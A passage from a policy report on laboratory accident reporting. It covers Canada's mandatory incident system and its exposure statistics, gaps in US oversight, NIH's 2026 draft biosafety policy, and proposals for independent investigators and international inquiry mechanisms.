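Segalés thinks a very similar virus must exist somewhere, probably in a country that has not published sequences from its own outbreaks. The EU team thought the virus's unusual genetic markers could help trace it if more sequences became available. A close relative found in pigs or pork from abroad would be direct evidence of where the virus came from, and the centre would no longer have to rely on the absence of a match in its freezers.

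## Canada and the United States: making laboratories report accidents

The scientists in Barcelona stopped talking to journalists after officials raised the possibility that their laboratory had caused an outbreak. In Taipei in December 2003, a researcher kept quiet about his illness before anyone suspected anything. The 44-year-old military scientist worked on the SARS virus in a BSL-4 laboratory and had probably infected himself while cleaning up leaked waste. He flew to Singapore for a conference, came home on 10 December and developed a fever the same day, but did not go to hospital until 16 December. Taiwan confirmed that he had SARS the next day, and Singapore quarantined people he had met there. Nobody else caught the disease.

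The dates come from official announcements, but the reason for the delay comes from press reports, which said he stayed at home because he feared disgracing himself and his institute. He may also have hoped that it was flu. If the reports are right, he was weighing certain humiliation against the chance of recovering without anyone finding out.

### When it pays to keep quiet

That choice can be written as a small calculation. Let R be what it costs a person to report an accident, including the paperwork, the embarrassment and any punishment. Let H be what it costs her if she hides the accident and somebody finds out, and let p be the probability that somebody does. A person who weighs only these things will report when

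R < p × H

Suppose that p, the chance of discovery, is 5%, and H, the trouble she would face if discovered, is 100 units. Hiding the accident would bring her 5 units of trouble on average, so she will report it only if reporting would bring less than 5. If reporting would bring 10, she will keep quiet, even though discovery would be ten times worse.

| Situation | p | H | She reports if R is below |
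|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Better records make discovery likelier | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Heavier penalty for hiding | 5% | 300 | 15 |
| Torn glove, and nobody falls ill | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |

With R at 10, she would report in the second and third rows but not in the first or the last. With R at 2, she would report in the first row as well. She would report in the last row only if R were almost zero, and even half an hour with a form probably puts R above 0.1. That may be why the Australian radiotherapy staff who discussed obstacles to reporting named lack of time more often than fear.

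Raising H, the penalty for hiding an accident, also discourages late reports, because someone who has kept quiet for two days must admit the silence as well as the accident. By the third day of his fever, the Taipei researcher would have had to explain why he had not come forward on the first. A grace period, like the ten days that American pilots have to write to NASA, makes it easier for someone who first kept quiet to report.

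The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this kind of choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) and showed that leniency towards people who report themselves need not weaken deterrence. If the authorities charge a self-reporter slightly less than p × H, say 4.9 in the first row, she will prefer to report. Someone deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about 5 either way, so the rule deters them about as much as before. The authorities no longer have to search for people who have come forward, and those people face a small certain penalty instead of a small chance of a heavy one.

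This is a good answer to managers who think that leniency makes people careless, at least for shortcuts that people choose to take. Nobody chooses to make a slip, so not penalizing one sacrifices even less deterrence. But the result depends on an authority that sets both penalties and sticks to them.

### Why the promise is hard to believe after a disaster

Suppose an institute promises the technician with the torn glove that she will lose only 2 by reporting. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the promise will fail, in which case she would lose 100. Her average loss from reporting is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100, or 11.8, well above the loss of 5 from hiding the accident. With these numbers, a chance of failure just over 3% is enough to keep her quiet.

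A researcher who reports a minor accident has little reason to doubt a promise not to punish her, because hardly anyone would gain by breaking it. After a disaster, bereaved families want somebody held responsible, and politicians have much to gain by satisfying them. The authority already has her account, so it would lose no information about that accident by breaking its promise. It would lose the trust of future reporters, but the next disaster may be decades away, when another official is in charge. Prosecutors and foreign governments may never have agreed to the promise. The authority also cannot protect her from disgrace, which the Taipei researcher reportedly feared.

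A disaster also makes reporting more likely in one way, because it brings investigators, who raise p. If the technician thinks they have an even chance of finding out, her expected loss from hiding is 50, and she will report as long as she believes the promise is more likely than not to hold. Good logs and stored samples also raise p, so they encourage people to report even if nobody ever consults them.

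### What Canada requires

Canada has made laboratories report accidents since December 2015. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and its regulations, a laboratory needs a licence to work with organisms in risk groups 2 to 4, and must tell the Public Health Agency of Canada about incidents without delay. A risk group grades the organism by how dangerous it is, from 1 to 4, whereas a biosafety level grades the precautions. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, describe three kinds of report:

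- **Exposures**, in which somebody had contact with an organism or toxin that could make them ill, whether or not it did.
- **Non-exposure incidents**, such as a lost sample, an accidental release, or the discovery that a laboratory has grown something it has no licence for.
- **Other events**, such as planned changes to a building that could affect containment.

The laboratory fills in a standard form online. Agency staff check it and review the laboratory's containment, and the agency's inspectors can recommend changes. After an exposure, the laboratory must also send a follow-up report giving the causes and what it has done about them. The agency publishes an analysis every year, with figures for each sector, such as hospitals or universities, but not for each laboratory.

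Failing to report an accident is an offence in Canada. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, it can lead to a notice of non-compliance, more frequent inspections or new conditions on the licence. Canada also leaves names out of what it publishes, which makes reporting less risky.

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian biosafety guideline* (2021) on incidents includes "Facts, not blame" among its eight guiding principles. It advises investigators to look for causes in processes and systems, and to share what people tell them only with those who need to know, partly to reduce fear of reprisal. It also recommends investigating near misses, and continuing until the team has found every possible root cause behind each contributing factor. Under the guideline, the people involved in an accident should preferably not be on the investigating team, because they have an interest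 in the result. Etsy, by contrast, brings them in to work out the timeline together. The two approaches are compatible as long as the investigators interview those people properly.

The guideline states that all this is advice, not a requirement. A laboratory that disciplined a technician for an honest mistake would go against the guideline without breaking any rule in it. The agency also enforces the law and issues the licences, so Canada has not followed James Reason's advice to keep the collection of reports separate from the power to punish.

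### Seventy-one exposures

In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) analysed 185 reports, of which 71 were confirmed exposures. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) did the same for 2022.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed exposure incidents | 40 | 71 |
| People exposed | 93 | 132 |
| Incidents per 100 licences | 3.8 | 6.75 |
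| Infections | 2 suspected | 1 confirmed, 2 suspected |
| Median time from incident to report | 5.5 days | 5 days |
| Incidents in which the laboratory cited human factors | 50% | 62% |
| ... written procedures | 48% | 38% |
| ... equipment | 35% | 34% |
| ... training | 18% | 32% |
| ... management and oversight | 25% | 28% |
| ... communication | 18% | 25% |

The agency later revised the 2022 count to 39 incidents, or 3.72 per 100 licences. The percentages add up to more than 100 because laboratories can cite several causes for one incident, and in 2024 they cited 2.35 on average.

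The rate has nearly doubled in two years, but this doesn't show that Canadian laboratories have become more dangerous. The rate is based on reports, so a safer country with more honest laboratories could have a higher rate than a careless one. The rate has also jumped before, from 4.64 per 100 licences in 2017 to 9.44 in 2018, then fell to 3.9 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted ordinary work. Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) reported 63 confirmed exposures in 2023. Tran and colleagues found that the 2024 rate was above the average for 2016 to 2023, but not by enough to rule out chance.

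The differences between sectors are larger and harder to explain. From 2016 to 2023, public health laboratories reported about 16.5 exposures a year per 100 licences, universities and hospitals nearly 11, and private companies just over 1. Companies may do less work with live cultures, do it more safely, or report fewer of their exposures. In 2024 each incident at a company exposed four people on average, more than in any other sector. This would fit with companies reporting mainly the accidents that were hard to hide because many people saw them, but a single large accident could produce the same average. In 2022 one incident exposed 47 people to *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a lingering fever, and accounted for half of that year's total.

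Some findings suggest that the system does get people to report. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, found that 96.6% of the 1,058 people exposed between 2016 and 2024 did not develop an infection. Many of those exposures would probably never have been discovered if staff had said nothing. One reason to report is to get treatment. Balbontin and colleagues found that 82% of people exposed from 2016 to 2022 got medical or occupational health care, or first aid, within a week. A person who may have breathed in *Brucella* has a strong motive to see a doctor, so R may be less than zero for her.

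The calculation also leaves out conscience. Since November 2021, Canadian laboratories have been able to report incidents that the law doesn't cover, such as exposures to a patient's untreated blood sample. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* counts 213 of these reports, 139 of them exposures. The laboratories could legally have kept quiet, so p × H was close to zero, but they reported anyway. The agency's *Exposure Incident Trends in the Public Health Sector* gives 573 compulsory exposure reports in nearly ten years. Nobody knows how many incidents laboratories left unreported under either system.

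No disaster has yet tested the arrangement. Laboratories rated the severity of their own 361 exposures from 2016 to 2022, placing two in the second-highest category and none in the highest.

### What "human factors" covers

Human factors have become the most common explanation for accidents, but this does not prove that careless technicians cause most of them. Technicians made up three-quarters of the people exposed in 2024, with a median of 8.5 years of laboratory experience, so most were not beginners.

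The category is very wide. It includes slips and lapses of concentration as well as violations such as cutting a corner. A just culture treats the two quite differently, and a published total that combines them can't show how often anybody acted recklessly. According to Balbontin and colleagues, the category also includes the decisions of managers who give staff too little time to work safely.

Changes to the reporting form seem to have affected the answers. Human factors made up 9% of the causes that laboratories cited in 2016 and 13% in 2017. In March 2018 the agency added questions with specific examples of human factors, and that year the share rose to 22%. Balbontin and colleagues think the examples may have helped people to recognise their own part in an incident. That is possible, so the rise is weak evidence about how people behaved.

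El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents*, built a statistical model of the 284 exposures from 2016 to 2020. Each additional mention of human interaction as a cause was associated with 1.11 times as many incidents in a month, and each additional mention of procedures with 1.13 times as many. They concluded that laboratories should concentrate on these two causes. But a month with more incidents will naturally contain more mentions of any common cause, and when they tested the causes one at a time, all seven categories rose with the number of incidents. They acknowledged that the system collects too little about the role of management. Because the reporting form barely asks about it, the analysis couldn't identify it as a cause.

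The written descriptions contain more of the second story. Tran and colleagues read the accounts of 70 incidents and found that many involved people working with cultures outside the safety cabinet, or without enough face protection. In their word count, "plate" was the most frequent word. Neither finding explains why experienced technicians were working at the open bench. In Birmingham, the investigators learned that the cabinet was too small only by asking the staff.

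### The American patchwork

The United States has no equivalent of the Canadian law. Whether a laboratory must report an accident to the federal government depends on the organism, the technique and the source of funding. Suppose the technician with the torn glove had also cut her finger. If the bacterium is on the list of especially dangerous agents, her institute must tell the regulators. If her laboratory has genetically modified the bacterium and her institute receives funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), it must tell NIH. If she was working with an ordinary strain that causes disease but isn't on the list, neither requirement applies, though a state or local rule might. *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026) sensibly proposes testing whether similar risks get similar oversight wherever the work takes place. The federal reporting rules fail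 this test, because whether the same cut must be reported can depend on who funds the institute.

Biosafety staff see other weaknesses. ABSA International (2026), their professional association, surveyed its members and sent NIH their comments without names. One member wanted to know whether institutions were under-reporting incidents, but saw no need for a law like Canada's. Another pointed out that NIH funds research and has no regulatory authority, so its rules don't cover laboratories it doesn't fund. A biosafety officer who had moved from defence research to a university said that breaking the rules had almost no consequences, and that the same person handed out the grants and oversaw compliance. These are individual opinions, but the last one describes the problem that Callaghan found at Pirbright, where the regulator also depended on the laboratory.

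### NIH's draft policy

On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft to replace its nearly 50-year-old guidelines. *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) would extend the rules from genetic engineering to all laboratory research with organisms and toxins that can harm people. The rules would apply to any institution that receives NIH money, including to work there that others fund. NIH (2026) also published a comparison of the current and proposed rules.

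| | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Genetic engineering | All laboratory research with human biohazards |
| What to report at once | Definite exposures at BSL-2, and definite or possible ones at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Every incident that NIH must hear about, within 24 hours |
| Full report | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Format | Any, with a recommended form | A compulsory form |
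| Who can read it | Anyone who makes a freedom-of-information request | Anyone, on the institution's website |

Under the draft, an institution would have to tell NIH about:

- any confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection
- any loss of containment that could put the community at risk
- any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including an equipment failure in which the backup worked
- any exposure at BSL-2 that needs treatment for the particular organism, beyond first aid
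- any breach of the rules at any level, such as starting work without the biosafety committee's approval.

Less serious incidents, such as a mouse bite at BSL-2 that needs only first aid, would go to the institution's own biosafety committee. Minor spills of low-risk organisms would generally need no report.

The third item is the most useful for learning. If a fan fails while its backup keeps running, nobody is harmed, and under the present rules NIH might never hear of it. The gap between the 24 hours and Canada's median of five days is smaller than it looks, because the American clock would start when the institution became aware of the incident. Canada counts from the incident itself, including any time the worker spent deciding whether to report it.

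The policy is still a draft, according to NIH's page for the *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The comment period closed on 19 October, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The rules would take effect six months after publication.

### One root cause and the lead scientist's name

Institutions would have to report on a standard form, and NIH's draft is in several ways a good outline for a post-mortem. Institutions would provide a plain-language timeline and details of equipment failures, protective clothing and the laboratory's written procedures. They would also list the changes they will make, with dates for any not yet made. Google's reviewers would want a named owner for each change, which the draft form does not include.

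The NIH form then tells the institution to "describe the root cause of this incident". A careful biosafety officer could list several contributing conditions there. But answers on the Canadian form changed when its examples did, so the wording matters, and a busy officer who is asked for one cause will probably give one. The NIH form has already asked about training and any departure from procedure, which makes "the researcher did not follow the procedure" the easiest answer. NIH's first example of a corrective action is training.

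The form has no questions about what the person saw, expected or assumed, which Allspaw most wanted engineers to be able to describe, or about how many people were on duty and how much work they had. At CDC in 2014, this form would have recorded that a scientist broke with good practice and contaminated a flu sample, but it would not have prompted anyone to mention the vaccine meeting that had the whole division rushing.

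The form names only one member of the institution's staff, the principal investigator, who leads the research. It identifies everyone else involved by job title, such as "graduate student", and leaves out building names and room numbers. This hides people's identities from strangers but not from colleagues. If a laboratory has only one graduate student, a colleague can work out who it was from the lead scientist's name and the date of the accident. GitLab's readers could not identify "team-member-1" so easily, because the company had many engineers.

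Naming the lead scientist has some merit. The lead scientist chooses the procedures, supervises the staff and decides how much work they take on, so the name draws attention to the person with power over the conditions and away from the technician. The name is also hard to keep secret, because the form asks for the grant number, which anyone can look up.

But the draft makes the same lead scientist responsible for reporting incidents to the committee. Each report would attach their name to an accident on a public website for at least five years, even if a delivery driver or a faulty freezer caused it. This raises their R, and they also strongly influence the R of everyone who works for them. A graduate student who needs a reference from her supervisor knows, without being threatened, that he would rather not have to report that she cut herself. NIH could reduce this pressure by naming a biosafety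 officer as the contact for each report and leaving the lead scientist's name and the grant number out of the public copy.

### Posting reports in public

Institutions would have to post every report, including those that go only to their own committee. NIH has moved in this direction by making committees publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025. At present, people have to request incident reports, as campaigners do. Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative campaign group, has put a large batch of them online.

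NIH received more than 200 comments before it wrote the draft. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, asked for full transparency about accidents at a meeting in January 2026, according to NIH (2026). The case for transparency is strong. An institution that knows its neighbours can read its reports will find it harder to leave a drain unrepaired for three years. A laboratory with the same freezer can learn from somebody else's accident, which Canada's yearly totals rarely allow. An institution with a long public record of small, frankly described accidents would also be easier to believe when it denied causing a large one, and the institute in Irkutsk had no such record.

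University safety staff asked for a different approach at a February meeting recorded by NIH (2026). One said that anonymous reporting would encourage people to report without fear of punishment. Others thought that risk should determine what goes to NIH, and that committees could decide which incidents were important enough. ABSA International also asked for risk-based reporting rules, though it supported openness and learning from incidents. The draft follows the advice on risk for mouse bites but not for paperwork. A laboratory that let its approval for harmless BSL-1 work lapse would have to notify NIH within 24 hours. The draft puts this requirement under a heading that refers to significant risks to human health.

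NIH invited comments on the draft itself and has said it may publish them. The comments will probably repeat this disagreement, because public reports let outsiders check on institutions but also give institutions a reason to write as little as possible. An institution could redact trade secrets and private information, and its lawyers would review every narrative knowing that a journalist or an injured worker's lawyer might read it.

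The two aims conflict less if the public report and the witness's account are separate documents. Aviation investigators publish their conclusions, but the use of witness statements is restricted. The NIH form combines the two, since the institution explains who did what in the same narrative that goes online. A graduate student who admits she skipped a step because she was late for her train has no assurance that her admission won't be published.

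NIH proposes one confidential channel, a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center. Institutions could voluntarily send it reports of near misses and failed procedures, and it would remove anything that identified a person or an institution. NIH would promise not to use the reports for enforcement or funding decisions. This resembles the arrangement in which NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, receives pilots' safety reports, and it would lower R more than any other part of the draft.

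The promise doesn't apply, however, if the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment. An infection may take ten days or more to appear, so an institution can't know whether it will be protected unless it delays its report to see whether anybody falls ill. The promise also binds only NIH, not the other regulators, and covers only voluntary reports. The failed fan at BSL-3 would be reported to NIH and then posted on the website anyway, so the centre would mostly receive the near misses from which there is least to learn.

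The draft offers institutions no lighter penalty for owning up to breaches they must report. NIH could add conditions to a grant or end it whether the institution confessed or an inspector found the breach, and either step could count against future funding. Kaplow and Shavell argued that a confessed breach should be penalized less than one an inspector finds. NIH could adopt this principle by adding a sentence that promises a lighter response to an honest breach that an institution reports before anyone else discovers it.

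The centre would accept reports only from institutions, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline. If a technician cut her finger and her supervisor preferred not to report it, she could not report it to the centre herself, and the draft includes no anonymous way for her to tell NIH.

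## Proposals for an independent investigator of laboratory accidents

Under its draft policy, NIH would write the safety rules and receive the accident reports while still funding much of the research. Several American biosafety specialists want to separate these jobs. Some would change how the existing regulators treat laboratories. Others would create a new agency, or a board that only investigates accidents.

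An investigator needs records and samples that a laboratory may not want to hand over, and witnesses who may not want to talk. So it matters what each proposal would let investigators seize, what it would keep out of court, and who would decide whether someone had been reckless.

### A just culture for dangerous research

Snyder and colleagues, who took the FAA's approach as a model, limit their proposal to research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic and research whose results somebody could misuse. It has four elements:

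1. a range of enforcement, from cooperation to legal penalties
2. a national system for non-punitive reporting of accidents and near misses
3. technical advice from the government, with legal protection for those who follow it
4. regular exchanges between the government and laboratories, and published accounts of accidents.

Under the first element, a regulator would normally start by helping an institution find and correct the causes of a problem. If the institution refused, delayed, repeated the problem or proved unable to fix it, the regulator would gradually escalate to fines and other penalties. Anyone who had acted recklessly or deliberately would face the most severe penalties immediately. Canada's regulator already works in much this way.

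The third element might have helped the CDC scientist who relied on a phone call with a colleague to learn how long to wait before declaring anthrax samples dead. The government once set up an advisory board for a similar purpose, to advise on difficult experiments, but agencies consulted it about only a handful, and only after the work was done.

The proposal's weak point is that reporting offers no protection in cases of "negligence or deliberate misconduct". Negligence usually means failing to take reasonable care, which can include a moment's inattention. The technician with the torn glove was arguably negligent if she forgot to check her gloves. The regulator might well treat her gently, since the ladder reserves immediate punishment for recklessness and deliberate misconduct, but she could not count on that when deciding whether to report. Pilots are better protected, because the FAA's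 waiver can cover a careless violation as long as it was inadvertent. Changing "negligence" to "recklessness" would solve most of the problem.

Snyder and colleagues also don't say who would decide that conduct was reckless, which was Dekker's main question about any just culture. Laboratories could copy the committees that decide on pilots' reports at US airlines, perhaps with a working technician from another institution in place of the union representative. Existing regulators would still conduct investigations and would keep their current powers to demand records.

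### The near-miss system that nobody built

In July 2014, a few weeks after CDC's anthrax accident, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in a cold room on the NIH campus, in a cardboard box from 1954. Two still contained live virus. The White House responded to this discovery and CDC's accidents by asking two committees for recommendations. One idea was a system for reporting accidents and near misses, similar to the one NASA runs for pilots.

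Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, found that by 2022 the government had carried out 16 of the committees' 33 recommended actions, partly carried out 11 and not carried out 6. It had not created the reporting system. They write that efforts were "lost or forgotten over time", which does little to explain the failure.

*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) gives more specific reasons. Institutions feared how others would use the information, and cited a series of articles in *USA Today*. They also had no common definition of a reportable incident, so an institution that reported everything would look more dangerous than one that reported little. Another government advisory report recommended a database of accidents and near misses in 2016, but the White House guidance that followed in January 2017 left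 it out. Lack of urgency was probably another reason, since nobody had fallen ill in the 2014 accidents, whereas the pilots' system followed a fatal crash.

One of the completed actions requires people who work with the most closely regulated organisms to learn how to reach a government inspector's anonymous hotline. The hotline is useful for reporting a dangerous colleague or manager, but it is not an accident reporting system, because it gives a technician little reason to describe her own slip and does not collect lessons for other laboratories.

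The 2023 finding still holds. *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* (Gillum, 2025) still describes shared incident reporting as something the government ought to fund. NIH's proposed confidential centre comes closest to such a system, but it is only a draft and would not accept reports from individuals.

Ritterson and Casagrande wanted the database partly because of their own work for NIH, which had hired their firm to assess the risks of experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. They found so little data on human error in laboratories that they had to borrow rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The only direct measurements they found came from a study of bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They estimated that a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail.

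A voluntary database could show which mistakes people make and what catches them, but not true error rates, because nobody would know how many errors went unreported. Ritterson and Casagrande also note that airline accident rates have fallen by about two-thirds since the early 1970s. The decline is weak evidence for reporting systems, since aircraft, training and warning equipment improved over the same period.

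### One national agency

In *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (2024), Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz propose that Congress combine the scattered biosafety and biosecurity rules under one independent agency. The agency would investigate accidents, run a central reporting system and a whistleblower hotline, keep a register of every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory, and take over the rules on dangerous organisms from CDC, NIH and the Department of Agriculture. Ryan Ritterson and colleagues had called for a similar agency in 2022.

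The agency's authority would extend to all life-science research, including private and classified work. This would fill a large gap in oversight. Koblentz (2024) told a Senate committee in *Origins of COVID-19* that private organisations do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, and that much of it falls outside federal oversight. In Reedley, California, officials discovered by chance that an illegal company was storing human pathogens without proper precautions.

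A national biosafety agency would not fund or conduct high-risk research, so it would avoid NIH's conflict of interest. But it would have a different conflict, because the same organisation would set the standards, inspect laboratories, collect reports of mistakes, investigate accidents and punish violations. Koblentz compares it to the FAA, but in aviation NASA collects pilots' reports and the NTSB investigates crashes, so the NTSB was free to fault the FAA over the Potomac collision. If a laboratory's ventilation failed, the biosafety agency might have to investigate its own decision to certify the building.

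Gillum and colleagues do not discuss whether investigators could legally order people to testify or hand over records, or whether witnesses' statements could be used in court. They want investigations to find causes and remedies and also to "ensure accountability". Koblentz calls for a "no-fault" system for reporting accidents, but does not explain how the agency would keep it separate from enforcement. The agency would presumably decide who had been reckless, with the courts hearing appeals. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by having one body receive the reports and another investigate.

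The agency would need new laws and new money, and Gillum and colleagues expect resistance from people who dislike new agencies and from groups that prefer to stay unregulated. They also warn that after a serious accident Congress might pass something less carefully designed. The best-known recent bill, Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act (reintroduced in 2025), would set up an independent board to decide whether the government may fund high-risk experiments. The board could stop a dangerous project before it began, but it would not investigate accidents.

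### A board that only investigates

In August 2020 the journal Issues in Science and Technology published *For the COVID-19 Era, a United States Disaster Investigation Board*, in which Glenn Corbett and Scott Gabriel Knowles proposed a permanent board to investigate disasters, beginning with the American response to COVID-19. The board would have a small staff and a network of vetted experts who could start work at once. It could subpoena documents and testimony, and anyone who hid, destroyed or delayed evidence would face criminal penalties.

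The standing staff are the best part of the idea because they could start work quickly. The Wuhan market was closed and disinfected long before governments agreed on an inquiry. The penalties would discourage people from hiding evidence, but Corbett and Knowles offer nothing that would make it less risky to tell the truth. A witness who feared prosecution could still refuse to testify, as Fauci did. Corbett and Knowles also want to place some of the board's scientists inside the health department and the federal emergency agency, both of which the board would often have to investigate.

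Their model was the NTSB and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Congress created the CSB in 1990 out of frustration with existing agencies' inadequate investigations of industrial disasters, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters* (2026). The board opened in 1998. It is supposed to have five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and has just over 40 employees, according to TribLive.

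The board's investigators can enter a plant, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify, but they cannot fine a company or change a regulation. By law, nobody may use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, as with the NTSB's. Other regulators, prosecutors and the courts decide whether anyone was reckless.

The board has also shown that this approach can work in a university. In 2010 it investigated an explosion that badly injured a graduate student in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech. It found that the university had failed to record and share the lessons of earlier incidents, and it made recommendations to the university, a scientific society and the workplace safety regulator.

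Unlike most of the software companies that Sillito and Pope studied, the CSB compares accidents with each other. In 2019 a storage terminal and a chemical plant in Texas and a refinery in Philadelphia had severe fires within nine months. The causes differed, but in each case workers could not safely reach the valves that would have cut off the fuel. In July 2024 the board recommended that regulators make companies consider valves that operators can close from a distance. *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the two federal regulators had still not done so by November 2026, when the board released a video on the subject. TribLive reports that companies tend to follow the board's advice anyway.

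The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* records that President Trump proposes to end the board's funding. This is his sixth attempt, according to OPB (2026). The White House argues that the board duplicates the work of the environmental and workplace safety regulators. This overlooks Congress's reason for wanting a separate investigator, which is that it can criticise those regulators as well as the companies.

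Congress has refused each time so far and gave the board $14 million for the year to September 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. In June a House committee considered a smaller budget for the following year, according to ArcaMax, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still publishing its own spending bills. Some of the companies the board might investigate want to keep it. A spokeswoman for the Chlorine Institute, an industry association, told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that the board "fills a vital role".

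These are the main differences between the American proposals and the existing board.

| | Who would investigate | What they could demand | What would stay out of court | Who would decide on recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues' just culture | Existing regulators | Whatever they can demand now | Not specified, though good-faith reports would bring no punishment | Not specified |
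| National biosafety agency | The agency | Access for inspections, with subpoenas not specified | Not specified | Presumably the agency, then the courts |
| Disaster board | The board and outside experts | Documents and testimony | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chemical Safety Board (existing) | The board's staff | Entry, documents and testimony | The board's conclusions, in suits for damages | Other regulators, prosecutors and courts |

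None of the three proposals sets out what would happen to witness statements. A law creating a laboratory investigator would need to cover this, and England's law on healthcare investigations is a better model than the CSB's law because it protects staff statements as well as investigators' conclusions.

### Secrecy, false accusations and capture

Some laboratories hold organisms that a terrorist might want, and nobody can withdraw dangerous information once it is on the internet. This is a good reason to leave such information out of a published report, but an account of an accident rarely needs it. CDC, for example, explained how two sets of tubes got mixed up without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It is harder to settle who should decide what to leave out, because a laboratory could hide embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. An investigator with security clearance could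 read everything and publish a shorter version, but the public would have to trust the investigator's judgement about the omissions.

Snyder and colleagues worry that people will make false reports to shut down research or damage a rival, so they would allow anonymous reports only if somebody can check that they are genuine. A malicious accuser would gain little from a confidential system that cannot punish anyone, because analysts would remove the rival's name and no inspection would follow. Whistleblower hotlines carry more risk because they exist to trigger inspections. Even an honest suspicion can do harm, as the scientists near Barcelona found, so an investigator should check a report before publishing the laboratory's name.

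The investigator might also become too close to the laboratories. Few people understand high-containment work, and most of them have spent their careers in it. Most members of the Birmingham smallpox inquiry came from the group that had approved the laboratory. A board could reduce the problem by recruiting engineers and accident investigators from other industries, consulting virologists on particular questions, and publishing everyone's connections to the laboratory. It could not remove the problem without giving up expertise in high-containment work.

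Governments can put pressure on an investigator too. A president who dislikes a board can leave its seats empty or propose to abolish it, and the CSB had only three of its five members in June 2025. Congress could make a new board's funding harder to cut by approving several years at a time. The amounts would be small. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute, would pay for significant progress in biosafety research and accident tracking.

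### Justice for victims

A man who catches a disease because of a laboratory accident might reasonably object to a law that keeps evidence from the court hearing his case. The usual reply is that such a law excludes only the investigators' conclusions and, in stronger versions, what witnesses told them. His lawyers could still obtain the freezer records and question the same technicians under oath. Without the protection, the technicians might have told the investigators nothing, and he would have no more evidence than he has with it.

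This reply is mostly right, but it does not cover every case. A technician might admit something to the investigator and then say in court that she can't remember, and a victim could lose a case that the technician's confidential statement would have won. Victims would need such statements less if they did not have to prove fault. The United States already compensates people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to show negligence. Laboratories could pay into a similar fund, although none of the proposals includes one. A fund would not satisfy a family that wanted a reckless director punished, so prosecutors would have to remain free to build a case from their own evidence.

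### What international bodies can compel

All these proposals are for one country, whose legislature can give an investigator the power to enter a building. Nobody has the power to enter a laboratory abroad when the government there wants to hide an escape.

| | What sets it in motion | Who investigates | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | An event that might become an international health emergency | The country itself, with WHO's help if it accepts | A reply to WHO's questions, but with no penalty for refusing |
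| Biological Weapons Convention | A complaint to the UN Security Council that a state has broken the treaty | Whoever the council appoints | Cooperation, if no permanent member vetoes the investigation |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | A state's report that somebody may have used a chemical or biological weapon | Experts whom the Secretary-General appoints | Nothing without the host country's consent |
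| Joint assessment mechanism (proposed) | A serious outbreak of unknown origin | A team under the Secretary-General | Nothing, unless states agree to new powers |

None of these arrangements protects a technician who talks to the investigators or sets out how to decide whether she was reckless, leaving both decisions to her own government.

The International Health Regulations cover laboratory accidents because they require countries to share information about unusual events, whatever the source. Countries amended the regulations in 2024, but Koblentz argues that the changes did not address the problem that some governments are unwilling to report outbreaks and others are unable to detect them.

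The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The treaty also concerns weapons, so an accident in a peaceful laboratory would not break it. It would have applied to Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any Security Council investigation. No state asked the Council for an investigation under the treaty until 2022, when Russia made accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

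The Secretary-General's Mechanism can investigate without the Security Council's approval, but its inspectors need permission to enter the country concerned. Syria's government itself requested an investigation of chemical weapons use in March 2013, then argued over its scope, and the inspectors did not reach Damascus until August. Requesting an investigation also implies that somebody has used a weapon, so a government that suspected an accident in a neighbouring country would be making a much graver accusation than it intended.

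The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, proposed the joint assessment mechanism to fill the gap between WHO, which deals with natural outbreaks, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which deals with attacks. Its investigators would start without assuming that an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, so a government could invite them without admitting fault, and other governments could request an investigation without making an accusation. A government could still refuse to let them investigate.

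Refusal also happens in democracies. Koblentz writes that when bird flu spread among American dairy cows in 2024, some farmers resisted testing their herds for fear of restrictions, and migrant workers avoided tests for fear of losing work or being deported. An investigator would have needed to offer the farmers compensation and the workers confidentiality before asking for samples.

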